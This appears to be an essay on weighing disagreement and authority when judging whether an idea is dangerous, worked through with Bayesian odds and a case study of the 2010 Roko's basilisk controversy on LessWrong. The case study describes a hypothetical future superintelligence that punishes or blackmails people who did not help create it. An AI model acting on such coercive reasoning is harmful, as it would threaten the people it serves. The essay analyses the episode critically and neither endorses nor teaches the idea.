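# When Capable People Call an Idea Dangerous and One Person Is Sure It Is Safe: How to Weigh Objectors, Authority and One's Own Judgment

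## The question, and the tools needed to answer it

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that asks how people should respond when others who seem at least as capable disagree with them. In one practical case, someone is convinced that an idea is safe to hold, publish or carry out, and several capable people say it is not. How much should their objection count?

Suppose a chemistry teacher has designed a demonstration with burning alcohol for a class of fourteen-year-olds. Four competent colleagues read the plan and call it dangerous. He has thought about it for longer than any of them, knows the apparatus, and is sure it is safe. He is the proponent of the plan and they are the objectors. A head teacher in a hurry might settle the matter by a vote, four to one. The proponent might reply that he has the best degree in the school. Both are appeals to authority, arguments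 that a claim is true because people of standing assert it. Neither is based on the physical facts that determine the danger, such as the vapour, the glass and the distance to the front row. Both may still carry some information, but it is hard to say how much.

### What "safe" means for an idea

The teacher can keep his plan in a notebook, print it in a magazine for other teachers, or light the burner. An idea is safe to think about if working through it harms nobody, including the thinker. It is safe to publish if readers are unlikely to do harm with it, either through malice or by copying it badly. It is safe to carry out if the act is unlikely to hurt anyone.

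A demonstration that is safe in his well-ventilated laboratory may be unsafe to publish, because some reader will try it in a classroom without a fume hood. Conversely, a plan too dangerous to carry out may be safe to publish as a warning. If his colleagues are judging whether the demonstration is safe to print in the magazine, while he is judging whether it is safe at his own bench, all five may be right.

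Whether something is safe also depends on what it is compared with. Sandman (2017), a risk communication consultant, notes in *Expert Disagreement* that when specialists call vaccination safe, they mean it is far safer than going unvaccinated for someone at risk of exposure to the disease. Likewise, the teacher's plan might be safer than the demonstration it replaces but more dangerous than showing a film.

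### How probable is the danger, and what should one do?

Even once the claim is definite, the dispute involves two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates disagreement over whether a claim is true from disagreement over whether to do something. Its example is a doctor, Laksha, whose colleagues cannot tell whether surgery or continued medication would serve her patient better. Laksha can suspend judgment about which is better, but while she deliberates, the patient goes without surgery, so she has in effect decided against it for now. A person can believe a claim with any degree of confidence, or stay neutral, but must either act or not act. However unsure the teacher is on Friday morning, he will either light the burner or leave it alone.

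For simplicity, the encyclopedia restates a dispute about action as a dispute about the claim "we should do this", with the warning that somebody still has to choose. But that claim mixes facts with values, which Sandman separates. "How safe is X?" is a technical question, "How safe is safe enough?" is a question of values, and "Should we do X?" depends on the answers to both. Technical experts deserve special credence only on the facts. The objectors' knowledge of chemistry gives extra weight to their estimate of the probability of a burn, but not to their view of whether a memorable lesson is worth a risk of one in five hundred.

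People often argue about probability when they disagree about values. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency and a campaigning group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, fought over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The agency's estimate of the health risk was ten or a hundred times lower than the group's; Sandman does not remember which, and says it did not matter. He asked a spokesperson on each side whether accepting the other side's numbers would change their position, and both said no. This is one consultant's recollection of two conversations, but anyone can repeat the test. If no probability of an accident would change what the teacher or his colleagues want to do, their disagreement is not about the probability.

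Conversely, someone may doubt a danger and still favour precautions against it. Sandman says he has little faith in climate models but suspects that the alarmed side is closer to right, and he thinks one need not be confident of this to support modest steps. The worse the loss would be, the more improbable a danger must be before one may ignore it.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and weak evidence

Answering the factual question requires a way to calculate how much a piece of news should change a probability. Bayes' theorem, a basic result of probability theory, provides one, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To convert odds back into a probability, the first number is divided by the sum of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes'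 Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, which is a probability of 7/12.

The odds before the news arrives are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. The rule that connects them is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For a warning, it is the probability of the warning if the idea is dangerous, divided by the probability of the warning if the idea is safe.

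Suppose a smoke alarm sounds on 95% of days with a fire and 5% of days without one. The likelihood ratio of its sounding is 0.95 divided by 0.05, which is 19. If a fire breaks out on one day in a thousand, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the alarm raises them to 19 to 999, a probability of just under 2%. If someone has left a pan of oil on the stove and the probability of fire is already 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the alarm raises them to 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. Silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05 divided by 0.95, or 1/19.

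| What happens | Prior odds of fire | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alarm sounds on an ordinary day | 1 to 999 | 19 | 19 to 999 | 1.9% |
| Good alarm sounds, pan on the stove | 1 to 9 | 19 | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| Good alarm stays silent, pan on the stove | 1 to 9 | 1/19 | 1 to 171 | 0.6% |
| Faulty alarm sounds, pan on the stove | 1 to 9 | 1.06 | 1.06 to 9 | 10.5% |

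The faulty alarm in the last row sounds in 95% of fires and on 90% of ordinary days. It catches as many fires as the good one, but hearing it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether there is a fire. Evidence is weak when its likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it is here. Warnings from a colleague who calls nine plans in ten dangerous are also weak evidence, even though he will be able to say after almost any accident that he warned everyone.

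"Weak" describes how far the evidence moves the odds, not where they end up. When the good alarm sounds on an ordinary day, it is strong evidence of a fire, but a fire is still very improbable. A danger that was probable from the start remains probable after a weak warning. Weak evidence still has value, because it can accumulate. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends thinking in logarithms of odds, which turns multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds its own amount. Several small amounts can add up to a large one if they are separate, which is why working out the effect of four objections requires a calculation that covers all five people.

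Two people can agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still reach very different conclusions because they held different beliefs beforehand. Suppose the teacher and an objector both accept that a spurt of flame in a trial run is four times as probable if the demonstration is dangerous as if it is safe. The teacher, who began at odds of 1 to 99 that it is dangerous, now puts the probability of danger at about 4%. The objector, who began at odds of 1 to 2, now puts it at 67%.

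### Experts and peers

When the warnings come from people instead of alarms, the likelihood ratio depends on how well each person can tell dangerous plans from safe ones. Someone who does this well is usually called an "expert", though Eder and Brössel report in *Experts* that no definition of the word is widely accepted. Grundmann gives a usable one in *Experts*. An expert in a domain at a given time has more evidence about its questions than most people, reasons from that evidence better than most people, and is competent enough as a result. The last condition is an absolute standard, and it excludes the phrenologist Franz Gall because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull.

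On this definition, a person is an expert only within a domain. The teacher's plan involves both combustion and the behaviour of fourteen-year-olds near a flame, and a colleague who is an expert on combustion may not be an expert on the behaviour. Expertise also differs from reputation, since charlatans can be well regarded and geniuses can go unrecognised. Having a good informant doesn't make someone an expert either. Grundmann imagines Max, who can answer any mathematical question because a famous mathematician is always at hand to tell him the answer, but who is not a mathematician himself. If Sandman is right that most expert opinion is secondhand, even among professionals, this condition excludes more people than one might expect.

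Philosophers also use "expert" in a narrower sense. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defines an expert as an adviser whose probability one adopts as one's own, whatever it is. Almost nobody meets this definition. For example, a listener who trusts a weather forecaster about snow would stop trusting her if she predicted a rain of eggplants.

The objectors may be no more expert than the proponent. They may instead be peers, meaning people about as well informed and as good at judging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the relevant factors as ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attention and intellectual virtues. Two people can differ on several of these and still be peers if the differences cancel out. Matheson's *Disagreement* jokingly suggests that exact equality is very rare.

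Peerhood is also ambiguous in a way that matters to someone who is sure of being right. A peer can be someone equally well placed to judge a question, or someone equally likely to be right when the two disagree. The encyclopedia illustrates the second sense with Danny and Janice, who take the same mathematics classes and know that when their answers differ, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%. When Danny learns that Janice's new answer differs from his, he has no reason to think his own is more likely to be correct. Someone who is very confident that the climate is warming may count Taylor as a peer only in the first sense. She regards Taylor as equally well placed to judge, but says that if Taylor denied the warming, Taylor would almost certainly be wrong. The teacher can likewise say that his colleagues judge demonstrations as well as he does but must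 have made a mistake about this one. Whether his confidence in the plan entitles him to say so is a large part of the dispute.

### Objections and assurances as testimony

Testimony is what people tell one another, though philosophers define it more or less broadly. The strictest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* is C. A. J. Coady's, which requires the speaker to have the competence or credentials to state the matter truly. Jennifer Lackey's broader definition covers any act of communication that the speaker reasonably intends, or the hearer reasonably takes, to convey the information. The broader definition suits a dispute about danger because the speakers' competence is itself in dispute.

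In that sense, "this is dangerous" and "this is safe" are both testimony. Each is a verdict, and its likelihood ratio depends on how often the speaker gives that verdict when it is false. A colleague who adds that alcohol vapour can travel along the bench to the flame has also given an argument, which the teacher can check without trusting the colleague.

"I am intelligent and I see no danger" is also testimony, given by the speaker about himself. Grundmann argues against asking people whether they are experts because false experts and overconfident people also say yes, and the claim to be intelligent is very weak evidence for the same reason. The weight of "I see no danger" depends on how often the speaker would have noticed a danger that was there. Suppose the teacher finds no danger in 95% of safe plans, but also finds none in 80% of dangerous ones. His assurance then has a likelihood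 ratio of 0.84, and it lowers a 10% probability of danger to about 8.6%. If he overlooked only 5% of dangers, the same assurance would lower it to 0.6%. A listener cannot tell from the assurance how often the teacher overlooks dangers, and the teacher may not know either.

Philosophers disagree about how testimony combines with the listener's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski holds that the word of a genuine authority replaces those reasons. Lackey objects that a churchgoer would then be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. She treats an authority's word as one strong reason among the rest. Multiplying odds fits Lackey's view, because what the listener already believed stays in the calculation.

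It also treats a person's verdict as an instrument reading. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes two people whose thermometers have been equally reliable in the past but now read 68 and 72 degrees. It would be odd for either person to favour a reading because it came from their own thermometer. It is much less clear whether the same holds for considered judgments about danger.

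### Four views

Philosophers and practical people have given four main answers to someone in the teacher's position. The first is to count the objectors. The teacher treats each verdict as evidence, weights it by the speaker's reliability and moves his belief towards the objectors'. Philosophers call this conciliation, and its critic Weatherson points out that it applies even when the teacher has already examined the objectors' reasons and found them weak. The second is to judge the argument by asking whether the reasons for expecting harm are good ones, giving no weight to who offers them. The third is steadfastness, the view that one may sometimes keep one's belief unchanged after learning that able people reject it. The fourth is that the teacher should not carry out the demonstration, even if he still believes it is safe.

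## Counting the objectors and weighting them by reliability

Under conciliation, the chemistry teacher should treat his own verdict on the demonstration as he would anyone else's. As with the two thermometers, a verdict isn't more accurate just because it is his. He and his four colleagues reached their verdicts in much the same way, by reading the plan and imagining what could go wrong, and all five sometimes make mistakes about such things.

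### Splitting a restaurant bill

The best-known argument for conciliation comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In his example, five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out in his head that each owes $43. Another, who is just as good at mental arithmetic and can see the bill just as clearly, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43, until somebody redoes the sum.

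To see why, suppose each friend gets sums like this right 95% of the time. The chance that he is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the reverse is equally likely. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. So if they disagree, each has a just under 49% chance of being right. He was entitled to be 95% confident before she spoke, but now he knows that this is one of the rare bills on which at least one of them made a mistake, and he has no evidence about who it was.

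If she gets 99% of such sums right and he still gets 95%, then when their answers differ, hers has an 83% chance of being right and his has a 16% chance. The four-point gap in reliability leads to odds of about five to one because she makes a mistake on one bill in a hundred and he makes one on every twentieth bill, on average.

Elga turns this into a general rule. A person who disagrees with an adviser should give themselves the same chance of being right that they would have given before thinking the question through, had they been told that a disagreement of this kind would arise. That chance depends on the circumstances. In a variant of the restaurant case, the friend announces that each person owes $450, more than the whole table's bill. Anyone asked in advance would have said that a person who gives such an answer has probably made a mistake, so there is no need to give her answer equal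 weight. The teacher can likewise discount a colleague's objection because she skimmed the plan between lessons, but not because the plan seems obviously safe to him and she must have misread it. He had that second reason only after reaching the conclusion they disagree about.

Elga also argues that favouring one's own verdict has an absurd consequence. Suppose the teacher and an equally reliable colleague read a hundred plans and disagree about twenty. If the teacher may be 70% confident in his own verdict each time merely because it is his, he should expect to have been right in fourteen of those cases and the colleague in six. He would then have apparent evidence that he is the better judge, even though no one has tested any of the plans. Elga concludes that the teacher was never entitled to 70% confidence, because he can't learn that he is the better judge just by disagreeing with a colleague.

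Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) applies this reasoning to nearly everything a person believes. He imagines two equally good judges who have shared all their reasons and still assign different probabilities to a claim. An onlooker who knows how good they are, but knows nothing about the question, would settle about halfway between them. Lewis sees no reason for either judge to do otherwise, since being one of the two doesn't make a judge more accurate. When there are many judges, one's own opinion becomes one among many, and the opinions of people who know more should count for more.

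Lewis wants people to keep forming their own opinions. He separates the conclusion a person reaches on their own from what they believe after taking other people's views into account. The teacher could tell the head, "My own reading is that it's safe, but given what the others say, I think it's probably dangerous." The first half is useful to everybody else. If he reported only his adjusted belief, the head would count his colleagues' opinions twice, once from them and once through him.

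The restaurant case is persuasive partly because the friends have split many bills before and used a calculator to check who was right each time. Warnings about danger are harder to check. When the teacher heeds a warning and drops a plan, nobody finds out whether the plan was safe, so a colleague's false alarms can go unnoticed for years. The rule still applies, but he has to estimate his colleagues' reliability without a record of how often they have been right.

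### The calculation for five people

Suppose one demonstration in ten of this kind is dangerous. The prior probability of danger is then 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each of the five teachers, when reading a plan, says "dangerous" with a probability of 0.8 if it is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. A verdict of "dangerous" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4. A verdict of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.8, which is 1/4. If their errors are independent, which is doubtful for colleagues who have discussed the plan over lunch, the ratios multiply:

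1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 64/9.

Odds of 64 to 9 are a probability of about 88%. The teacher's verdict cancels one of the four warnings, because he is exactly as reliable as each of the others, and the remaining three warnings raise the probability to that level.

His verdict would need a likelihood ratio of 1/256 to cancel all four warnings and bring the probability back to 10%. Even if he approved every safe plan, he could approve only one dangerous plan in 256. To know this about himself, he would have to have judged hundreds of dangerous plans and later found out that they were dangerous. Even to bring the probability down to 50%, he could approve no more than one dangerous plan in 28.

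Counting votes gives four out of five, or 80%, which is close to 88% only by coincidence, because a vote count leaves out the prior. If only one such demonstration in a hundred is dangerous, the same five verdicts give odds of 64 to 99, or a 39% probability of danger.

The result depends even more on how often the objectors call safe plans dangerous. Suppose the four still call 80% of dangerous plans dangerous, but also call 60% of safe plans dangerous. Each warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.6, or 4/3. Together, the four warnings multiply the odds of danger by only about 3.2, and the teacher's "safe" divides them by 4. The probability of danger falls to about 8%, lower than before anyone spoke, even though the objectors outnumber him four to one.

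The table gives the probability of danger for different numbers of objectors, always with a prior of 10% and one proponent whose "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

| Objectors | They call 20% of safe plans dangerous | They call 40% of safe plans dangerous | They call 60% of safe plans dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 88% | 31% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 88% | 22% |

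Eight objectors with a false-alarm rate of 40% provide exactly as much evidence as four with a rate of 20%. At a rate of 60%, it would take about twenty. A head teacher deciding how seriously to take the four should therefore consider both their number and how often each of them objects to things that turn out well.

The four objectors' skill at catching real dangers matters less here than their skill at avoiding false alarms. If they caught 95% of dangerous plans instead of 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, the probability that the plan is dangerous would rise only from 88% to 93%. If they still caught 80% but their false-alarm rate rose to 35%, that probability would fall to 43%.

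The teacher often won't know whether a colleague is careful or an alarmist. Suppose he thinks the two are equally likely. A careful colleague has the original false-alarm rate of 20%, while an alarmist calls 80% of all plans dangerous, regardless of whether they are. One warning then raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 15%. It also lowers the probability that this colleague is careful from 50% to about 25%, because most warnings come from alarmists. If he is equally unsure about all four colleagues, their warnings and his own verdict together leave the probability of danger at about 15%.

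Taking the objectors into account also requires choosing how to combine the verdicts. People often describe conciliation as "splitting the difference", which suggests averaging. After reading the plan alone, each of the four careful objectors should put the probability of danger at 31%, and the teacher should put it at 3%. The average of the five is 25%, but multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 88%, much higher than any individual estimate. Averaging suits people who are all reacting to the same evidence, such as four objectors who noticed the same bottle of alcohol, while multiplying is appropriate when their errors are separate.

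### A tally on LessWrong in 2010

In 2010 several people publicly tried to do this calculation for an idea that some of them refused to read. That July a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, that a sufficiently powerful future AI might have an incentive to punish people who had imagined it and not helped to create it, in which case merely hearing the argument would put a person at risk. Readers later named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the site's reference page on the affair, LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and the discussion under it and banned the topic for several years.

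By December, most of the discussion in *Best career models for doing research?* was about the ban, although the thread began as a question about whether to do research outside a university. One commenter explained why people who said "it's not dangerous!" were failing to persuade others. The commenter started with a prior and revised it once for each person known to have engaged with the idea, but gave only the direction of each revision. The last column therefore uses numbers from the teacher's case, with a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 4 or 1/4 for each verdict.

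| Person | What the commenter took as the verdict | Revision | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Read the idea and decided to censor it | Up | 31% |
| Roko | Seemed to wish he had never thought of it | Up | 64% |
| Vladimir Nesov, a regular user | Read the idea and decided it was dangerous | Up | 88% |
| Vaniver, another user | Read the idea and decided it was not dangerous | Down | 64% |

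The posterior was higher than the prior. The commenter wrote that Vaniver would have to be a better reasoner than the other three put together to bring it back down. The arithmetic is right, since three warnings with a ratio of 4 each multiply the odds by 64, and one assurance would need a ratio of 1/64 to cancel them. The commenter also weighted people sensibly, by how well each reasons in general and how much of that ability they had applied to this question.

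The commenter had a good reason to count people. They hadn't understood the idea when Roko first posted it, and they didn't want to study something that might harm them. They could get no stronger evidence, so they relied on what other people had concluded. They admitted that this evidence was weak, but pointed out that this didn't justify preferring their own unsupported opinion.

Their conclusion was less sound. They would decide that the idea was safe only if the posterior fell back to roughly the prior or below it. But if the prior had been one in a thousand, the same four verdicts would have raised the probability of danger only to 1.6%. The tally was a reason to raise the probability, but the final figure also depended on the prior, which nobody in the exchange had stated.

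Reasoning ability is also a poor guide to the false-alarm rate the calculation needs. Yudkowsky could reason better than anyone else on the site and still have a high false-alarm rate for this sort of idea, particularly if he thought false alarms did little harm. Another user similarly objected that experts tend to be overconfident just outside their own field, and that Yudkowsky's record on judging risks was less impressive than his record on writing about rationality.

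The commenter then compared good reasoning to an immune system. If three people with weak immune systems catch an infection and one with a strong immune system doesn't, the bacterium probably isn't very virulent. If all four seem to have strong immune systems, the three may be weaker than they look or just unlucky. Alternatively, the fourth may not have been properly exposed or may have some special immunity. The commenter favoured the last two explanations. Vaniver also favoured immunity, and added that the other three could equally be described as unusually vulnerable.

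If that is right, the four verdicts may not conflict, because an argument can distress people who already accept its assumptions and be safe for everyone else. Multiplying the verdicts together would then combine measurements of different things. Another user suggested that people who had learned to think in the same way might share a blind spot, just as a single virus can destroy a field planted with one variety. If so, the agreement of three regulars is weaker evidence than it seems.

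Others in the thread questioned the count. One user pointed out that more than four people had read the idea and suggested a poll, then immediately objected that majorities often believe stupid things. The commenter replied that this is a problem only if everyone gets equal weight, and gave a fuller list from memory, with four people supporting the ban and three opposing it. Further names brought the number of opponents of the ban to five.

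With equal weights, this longer list reverses the result, because four verdicts of "dangerous" and five of "safe" would lower a 10% probability of danger to about 3%. The commenter said that the five still didn't outweigh the four, which could easily be true. If each of the four judges 85% of ideas correctly and each of the five judges 80% correctly, the four warnings multiply the odds of danger by about 1,031 and the five assurances divide them by 1,024. The two sides then almost exactly balance, so the result depends on a five-point difference in reliability that nobody had measured.

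The list also confused whether the idea was dangerous with whether it should be banned. One critic of the ban wrote that he and Yudkowsky probably agreed closely on how threatening the idea was, but disagreed about the harm of censorship. Someone like him should be counted as opposing the ban, but not as judging the idea safe.

The commenter had described people who said nothing as "sidelined". One of these silent readers objected that treating silence as having no opinion would reward people for posting "me too". The commenter answered that silent people should count as evenly split. The reader replied that one could do better by running a poll or by looking at what kinds of people tended to hold each view.

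The reader was right that an even split is an arbitrary guess. Suppose ten more teachers read the plan for the demonstration, judge it as well as the first five did, and keep quiet. Suppose also that teachers who see a danger speak up half the time, and those who see none speak up one time in twenty. Each of the ten then has a 59% chance of staying silent if the plan is dangerous and an 86% chance if it is safe, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.69. Ten such silences divide the odds of danger by about 43, lowering the probability from the original 88% to 14%. If the ten never opened the plan, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

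Most of LessWrong's silent readers were probably somewhere in between. The reader who had objected rated the danger very low and guessed that well over half the site agreed, but considered this agreement poor evidence because people would tend to hold that view before learning much about the topic.

### What the deletion was evidence of

Only one of the three warnings in the tally was a plain statement that the idea was dangerous. Roko's was an expression of regret for his post. A user pointed out that he seemed to have come to regret it after talking to Yudkowsky, so his regret was not fully independent confirmation. The commenter argued from Aumann's theorem, a result about how ideal reasoners come to agree, that the conversation had lost no information. Roko confirmed that he had exchanged private emails with Yudkowsky and one other person. He also said he hadn't thought the material through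 when he posted it, so some of his regret may have come from his own later thinking.

Yudkowsky's warning was his deletion of the post, which the commenter took to mean that he had read the idea and found it dangerous. *Roko's basilisk* reproduces a later explanation in which Yudkowsky gave a different reason. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's argument might be correct. He removed the post because he was "afraid some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard, and because he saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. He wrote that since there was no benefit, the probability that the argument was true didn't matter.

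A moderator who follows that rule will delete many harmless ideas. Suppose he removes 95% of the dangerous posts and 90% of the safe ones. His deletions have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, the same as the faulty smoke alarm's. Replacing Yudkowsky's ratio of 4 with 1.06 lowers the tally's result from 64% to about 32%. If Roko's regret came entirely from Yudkowsky's reaction, it adds no further evidence, and the result falls to 10.5%, barely above the starting probability.

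Yudkowsky gave this explanation after the affair had become an embarrassment, so it deserves some suspicion. He sounded more alarmed in his comment at the time of the ban, where he wrote that Roko had potentially given a superintelligence more reason to blackmail people, and that it takes real cleverness to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought. Someone reading it in December could fairly take it as a warning. But he also doubted that anybody knew enough detail for the threat to work, and said that this was an area in which to be extremely conservative. He wanted to spare people nightmares too, which are a harm whether or not the argument is sound. Roko had written in his post that one person had already had them.

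The deletion is best read as a judgment about publishing, made with a very low threshold for caution and perhaps some worry about a family of related ideas. It is weak evidence about whether Roko's argument was right. Another participant in the thread, whose work Roko had drawn on, took a similar position. He thought reading the material would be bad for most people on balance because of a small probability of a large harm, but he also thought deleting it had been a mistake because the deletion led more people to read it. A list of verdicts would put him under "dangerous", although he thought the harm improbable.

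The ban also distorted the evidence for anyone who later tried to count the objectors. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, reports that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument in the original discussion. Yudkowsky deleted that discussion along with the post, so the deletion became the most visible sign of what anyone thought. Outsiders drew the same inference as the commenter in December, though with less sympathy. An anonymous editor on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, wrote that LessWrong's members really believed in the danger, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* described them as "freaked out". According to the reference page, none of the sources that repeated this claim offered evidence for it beyond the moderation.

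## Judging the argument instead of the people

A head teacher who knows only the five verdicts can do little except weigh them. But one of the four colleagues has warned that alcohol vapour can travel along the bench to the flame and catch fire, and whether she is right does not depend on her qualifications. People who prefer to judge the argument say the teacher should ask whether reasons like hers are good, not how many able people disagree with him.

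### Appeals to modesty and appeals to experts

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke described three ways in which people win arguments without showing that they are right. One is to cite someone so learned or high-ranking that contradicting them would seem insolent. Locke called this the *argumentum ad verecundiam*, or argument to modesty. He thought it could silence people but not teach them anything, because someone may give way out of good manners or ignorance. He believed that only arguments about the matter itself add to anyone's knowledge.

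ICAR's *Modesty*, an entry by a French research laboratory, separates the argument to modesty from the appeal to authority. The speaker appeals to an authority, and the listener submits out of modesty. Suppose the head of science calls the demonstration dangerous and the teacher, who is new to the school, drops the subject. His colleagues may think she persuaded him, but his silence shows only that he is polite.

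The teacher can also make another mistake on Locke's list. "Prove that it's dangerous or admit that it's safe" is an *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, which requires an opponent either to accept a claim or to produce something better. The vapour can be flammable even if a colleague can't prove it over lunch.

Locke's warning leaves open what to do about experts whose reasons one can't check. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats an appeal to expert opinion as reasonable but defeasible, so it stands until somebody finds a reason against it. In his version, when an expert in a subject asserts a claim within that subject, the listener provisionally concludes that the claim is true. He gives six questions for testing such an argument, which the teacher could ask about a colleague's warning.

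| Walton's question | Asked about a colleague who calls the demonstration dangerous |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | Has she run flame demonstrations, or only read about them? |
| Field: does the claim fall within the source's field? | She knows combustion, but does she know how fourteen-year-olds behave near a flame? |
| Opinion: what did the source say that implies the claim? | Did she say "dangerous", or "I wouldn't do it with that class"? |
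| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | Does she want the laboratory for herself on Fridays? |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | What do the fire service and other chemistry teachers say? |
| Backup evidence: does the source have evidence? | Has she measured how far the vapour spreads, or seen an accident? |

Walton recognises that some of these questions defeat the argument merely by being asked, while others need evidence behind them. If the colleague can't say what her warning rests on, the teacher has a fair reason to doubt it. But if merely asking "Are you biased?" were enough to defeat the argument, anybody could dismiss any warning. Walton proposes deciding for each question whether the person relying on the expert must answer it or the doubter must support it with evidence.

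He also uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting a claim and undercutting the argument for it. An object that looks red is probably red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts that inference, but the object may still be red. Likewise, showing that the colleague knows nothing about combustion removes a reason to think the demonstration is dangerous but gives no reason to think it is safe.

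The question about backup evidence differs from the rest because a full answer to it can make them unnecessary. If the colleague shows the teacher her measurements and he can follow them, her credibility matters much less.

### How an argument screens off authority

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why, using two pairs of speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each tell a listener named Arthur something surprising about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% probable and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie, whom Arthur knows nothing about, each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his reasons in detail, with references, while Ernie's argument requires several leaps of faith. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90% probable and Ernie's 10%.

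The difference between authority and argument appears when Arthur obtains the missing information. He learns that Barry and Charles have equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Barry's advantage over Charles almost vanishes, while David keeps nearly all of his advantage over Ernie. A speaker's authority adds little once someone fully knows the argument, but a person who knows only the authority can still learn much from the argument.

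Ordinary probability theory covers this asymmetry. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so the state of the sprinkler screens off the time of day.

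For experts, he proposes the chain

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief.

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who notice those arguments tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists somewhere. Once the listener knows how good the argument is, the belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

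Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans for school demonstrations are dangerous. The argument that a plan is dangerous is strong for 90% of the dangerous plans and, misleadingly, for 10% of the safe ones. It is weak for the rest. A colleague objects to 80% of the plans where the argument is strong and to 20% of those where it is weak. Nothing else affects whether she objects.

| Argument for danger | Colleague's verdict | Dangerous plans | Safe plans | Share that are dangerous |
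|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Objects | 72 | 72 | 50% |
| Strong | Doesn't object | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Weak | Objects | 2 | 162 | 1.2% |
| Weak | Doesn't object | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |

She objects to 308 plans, of which 74 are dangerous. Someone who knows only that she objects should raise the probability of danger from 10% to 24%. Someone who knows that the argument is weak should put it at 1.2%, whether she objects or not. Forty more colleagues who react only to the same argument would not change that estimate. The four warnings raised the probability to 88% for a listener who knew only the verdicts.

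An objector's argument may not be what caused her belief. Suppose the colleague took fright when she first saw the word "alcohol" and looked for an argument afterwards. Refuting that argument wouldn't address the actual cause of her belief. If she had once seen a flash fire in a similar lesson, her fright would still be evidence of danger, however poor her argument. Yudkowsky rules this out in his example by having Ernie give every step and every source he relied on, but few people who object to a plan in conversation are that thorough.

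When Yudkowsky later deleted Roko's post, in 2010, people who hadn't read its argument had little to judge it by except the authority of those who had.

### The proponent's intelligence

This reasoning applies to the teacher as well as to his colleagues. Suppose he argues that the demonstration is safe because the bottle is capped and stands three metres from the burner. Anyone who can judge that argument, including the teacher, learns nothing more about the risk of fire from his excellent degree. He already knows the argument, so if he becomes more confident because a clever man thought of it, he is counting it twice.

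Someone who says "I am intelligent and I see no danger" is only reporting that they looked for a danger and found none. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares two claims of this form. One is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The other is that a drug is safe because a medical journal has reported fifty studies that found no side effects. The drug claim is much stronger because fifty studies would probably have found serious side effects if there were any.

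The teacher's search for dangers should be judged the same way. A list of what he checked is better evidence of whether he would have noticed a danger than his intelligence, which is at best an indirect clue. If the list covers spills, sleeves and the distance to the front row, but not refilling the dish while it is still hot, he hasn't checked for that danger, however clever he is. We also don't need to know how clever he is if the list is complete and every check is sound.

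### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

Moti Mizrahi goes further in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (2013), arguing that an expert's word is poor evidence even when nobody has given an argument. When we don't know whether a claim is true, he argues, inferring that it is true because an expert says so is weak unless the expert's saying so makes it significantly more likely to be true. He concludes that it doesn't, citing research on expertise which found that experts do little better than chance and far worse than decision procedures.

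Mizrahi restricts the thesis to cases in which the expert's judgment is the only reason for believing the claim. If there is independent evidence, we can "cut the middleman", as he puts it in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* (2018), and appeal to the evidence directly. This is close to screening off, although Yudkowsky's reasoning doesn't require experts to be unreliable.

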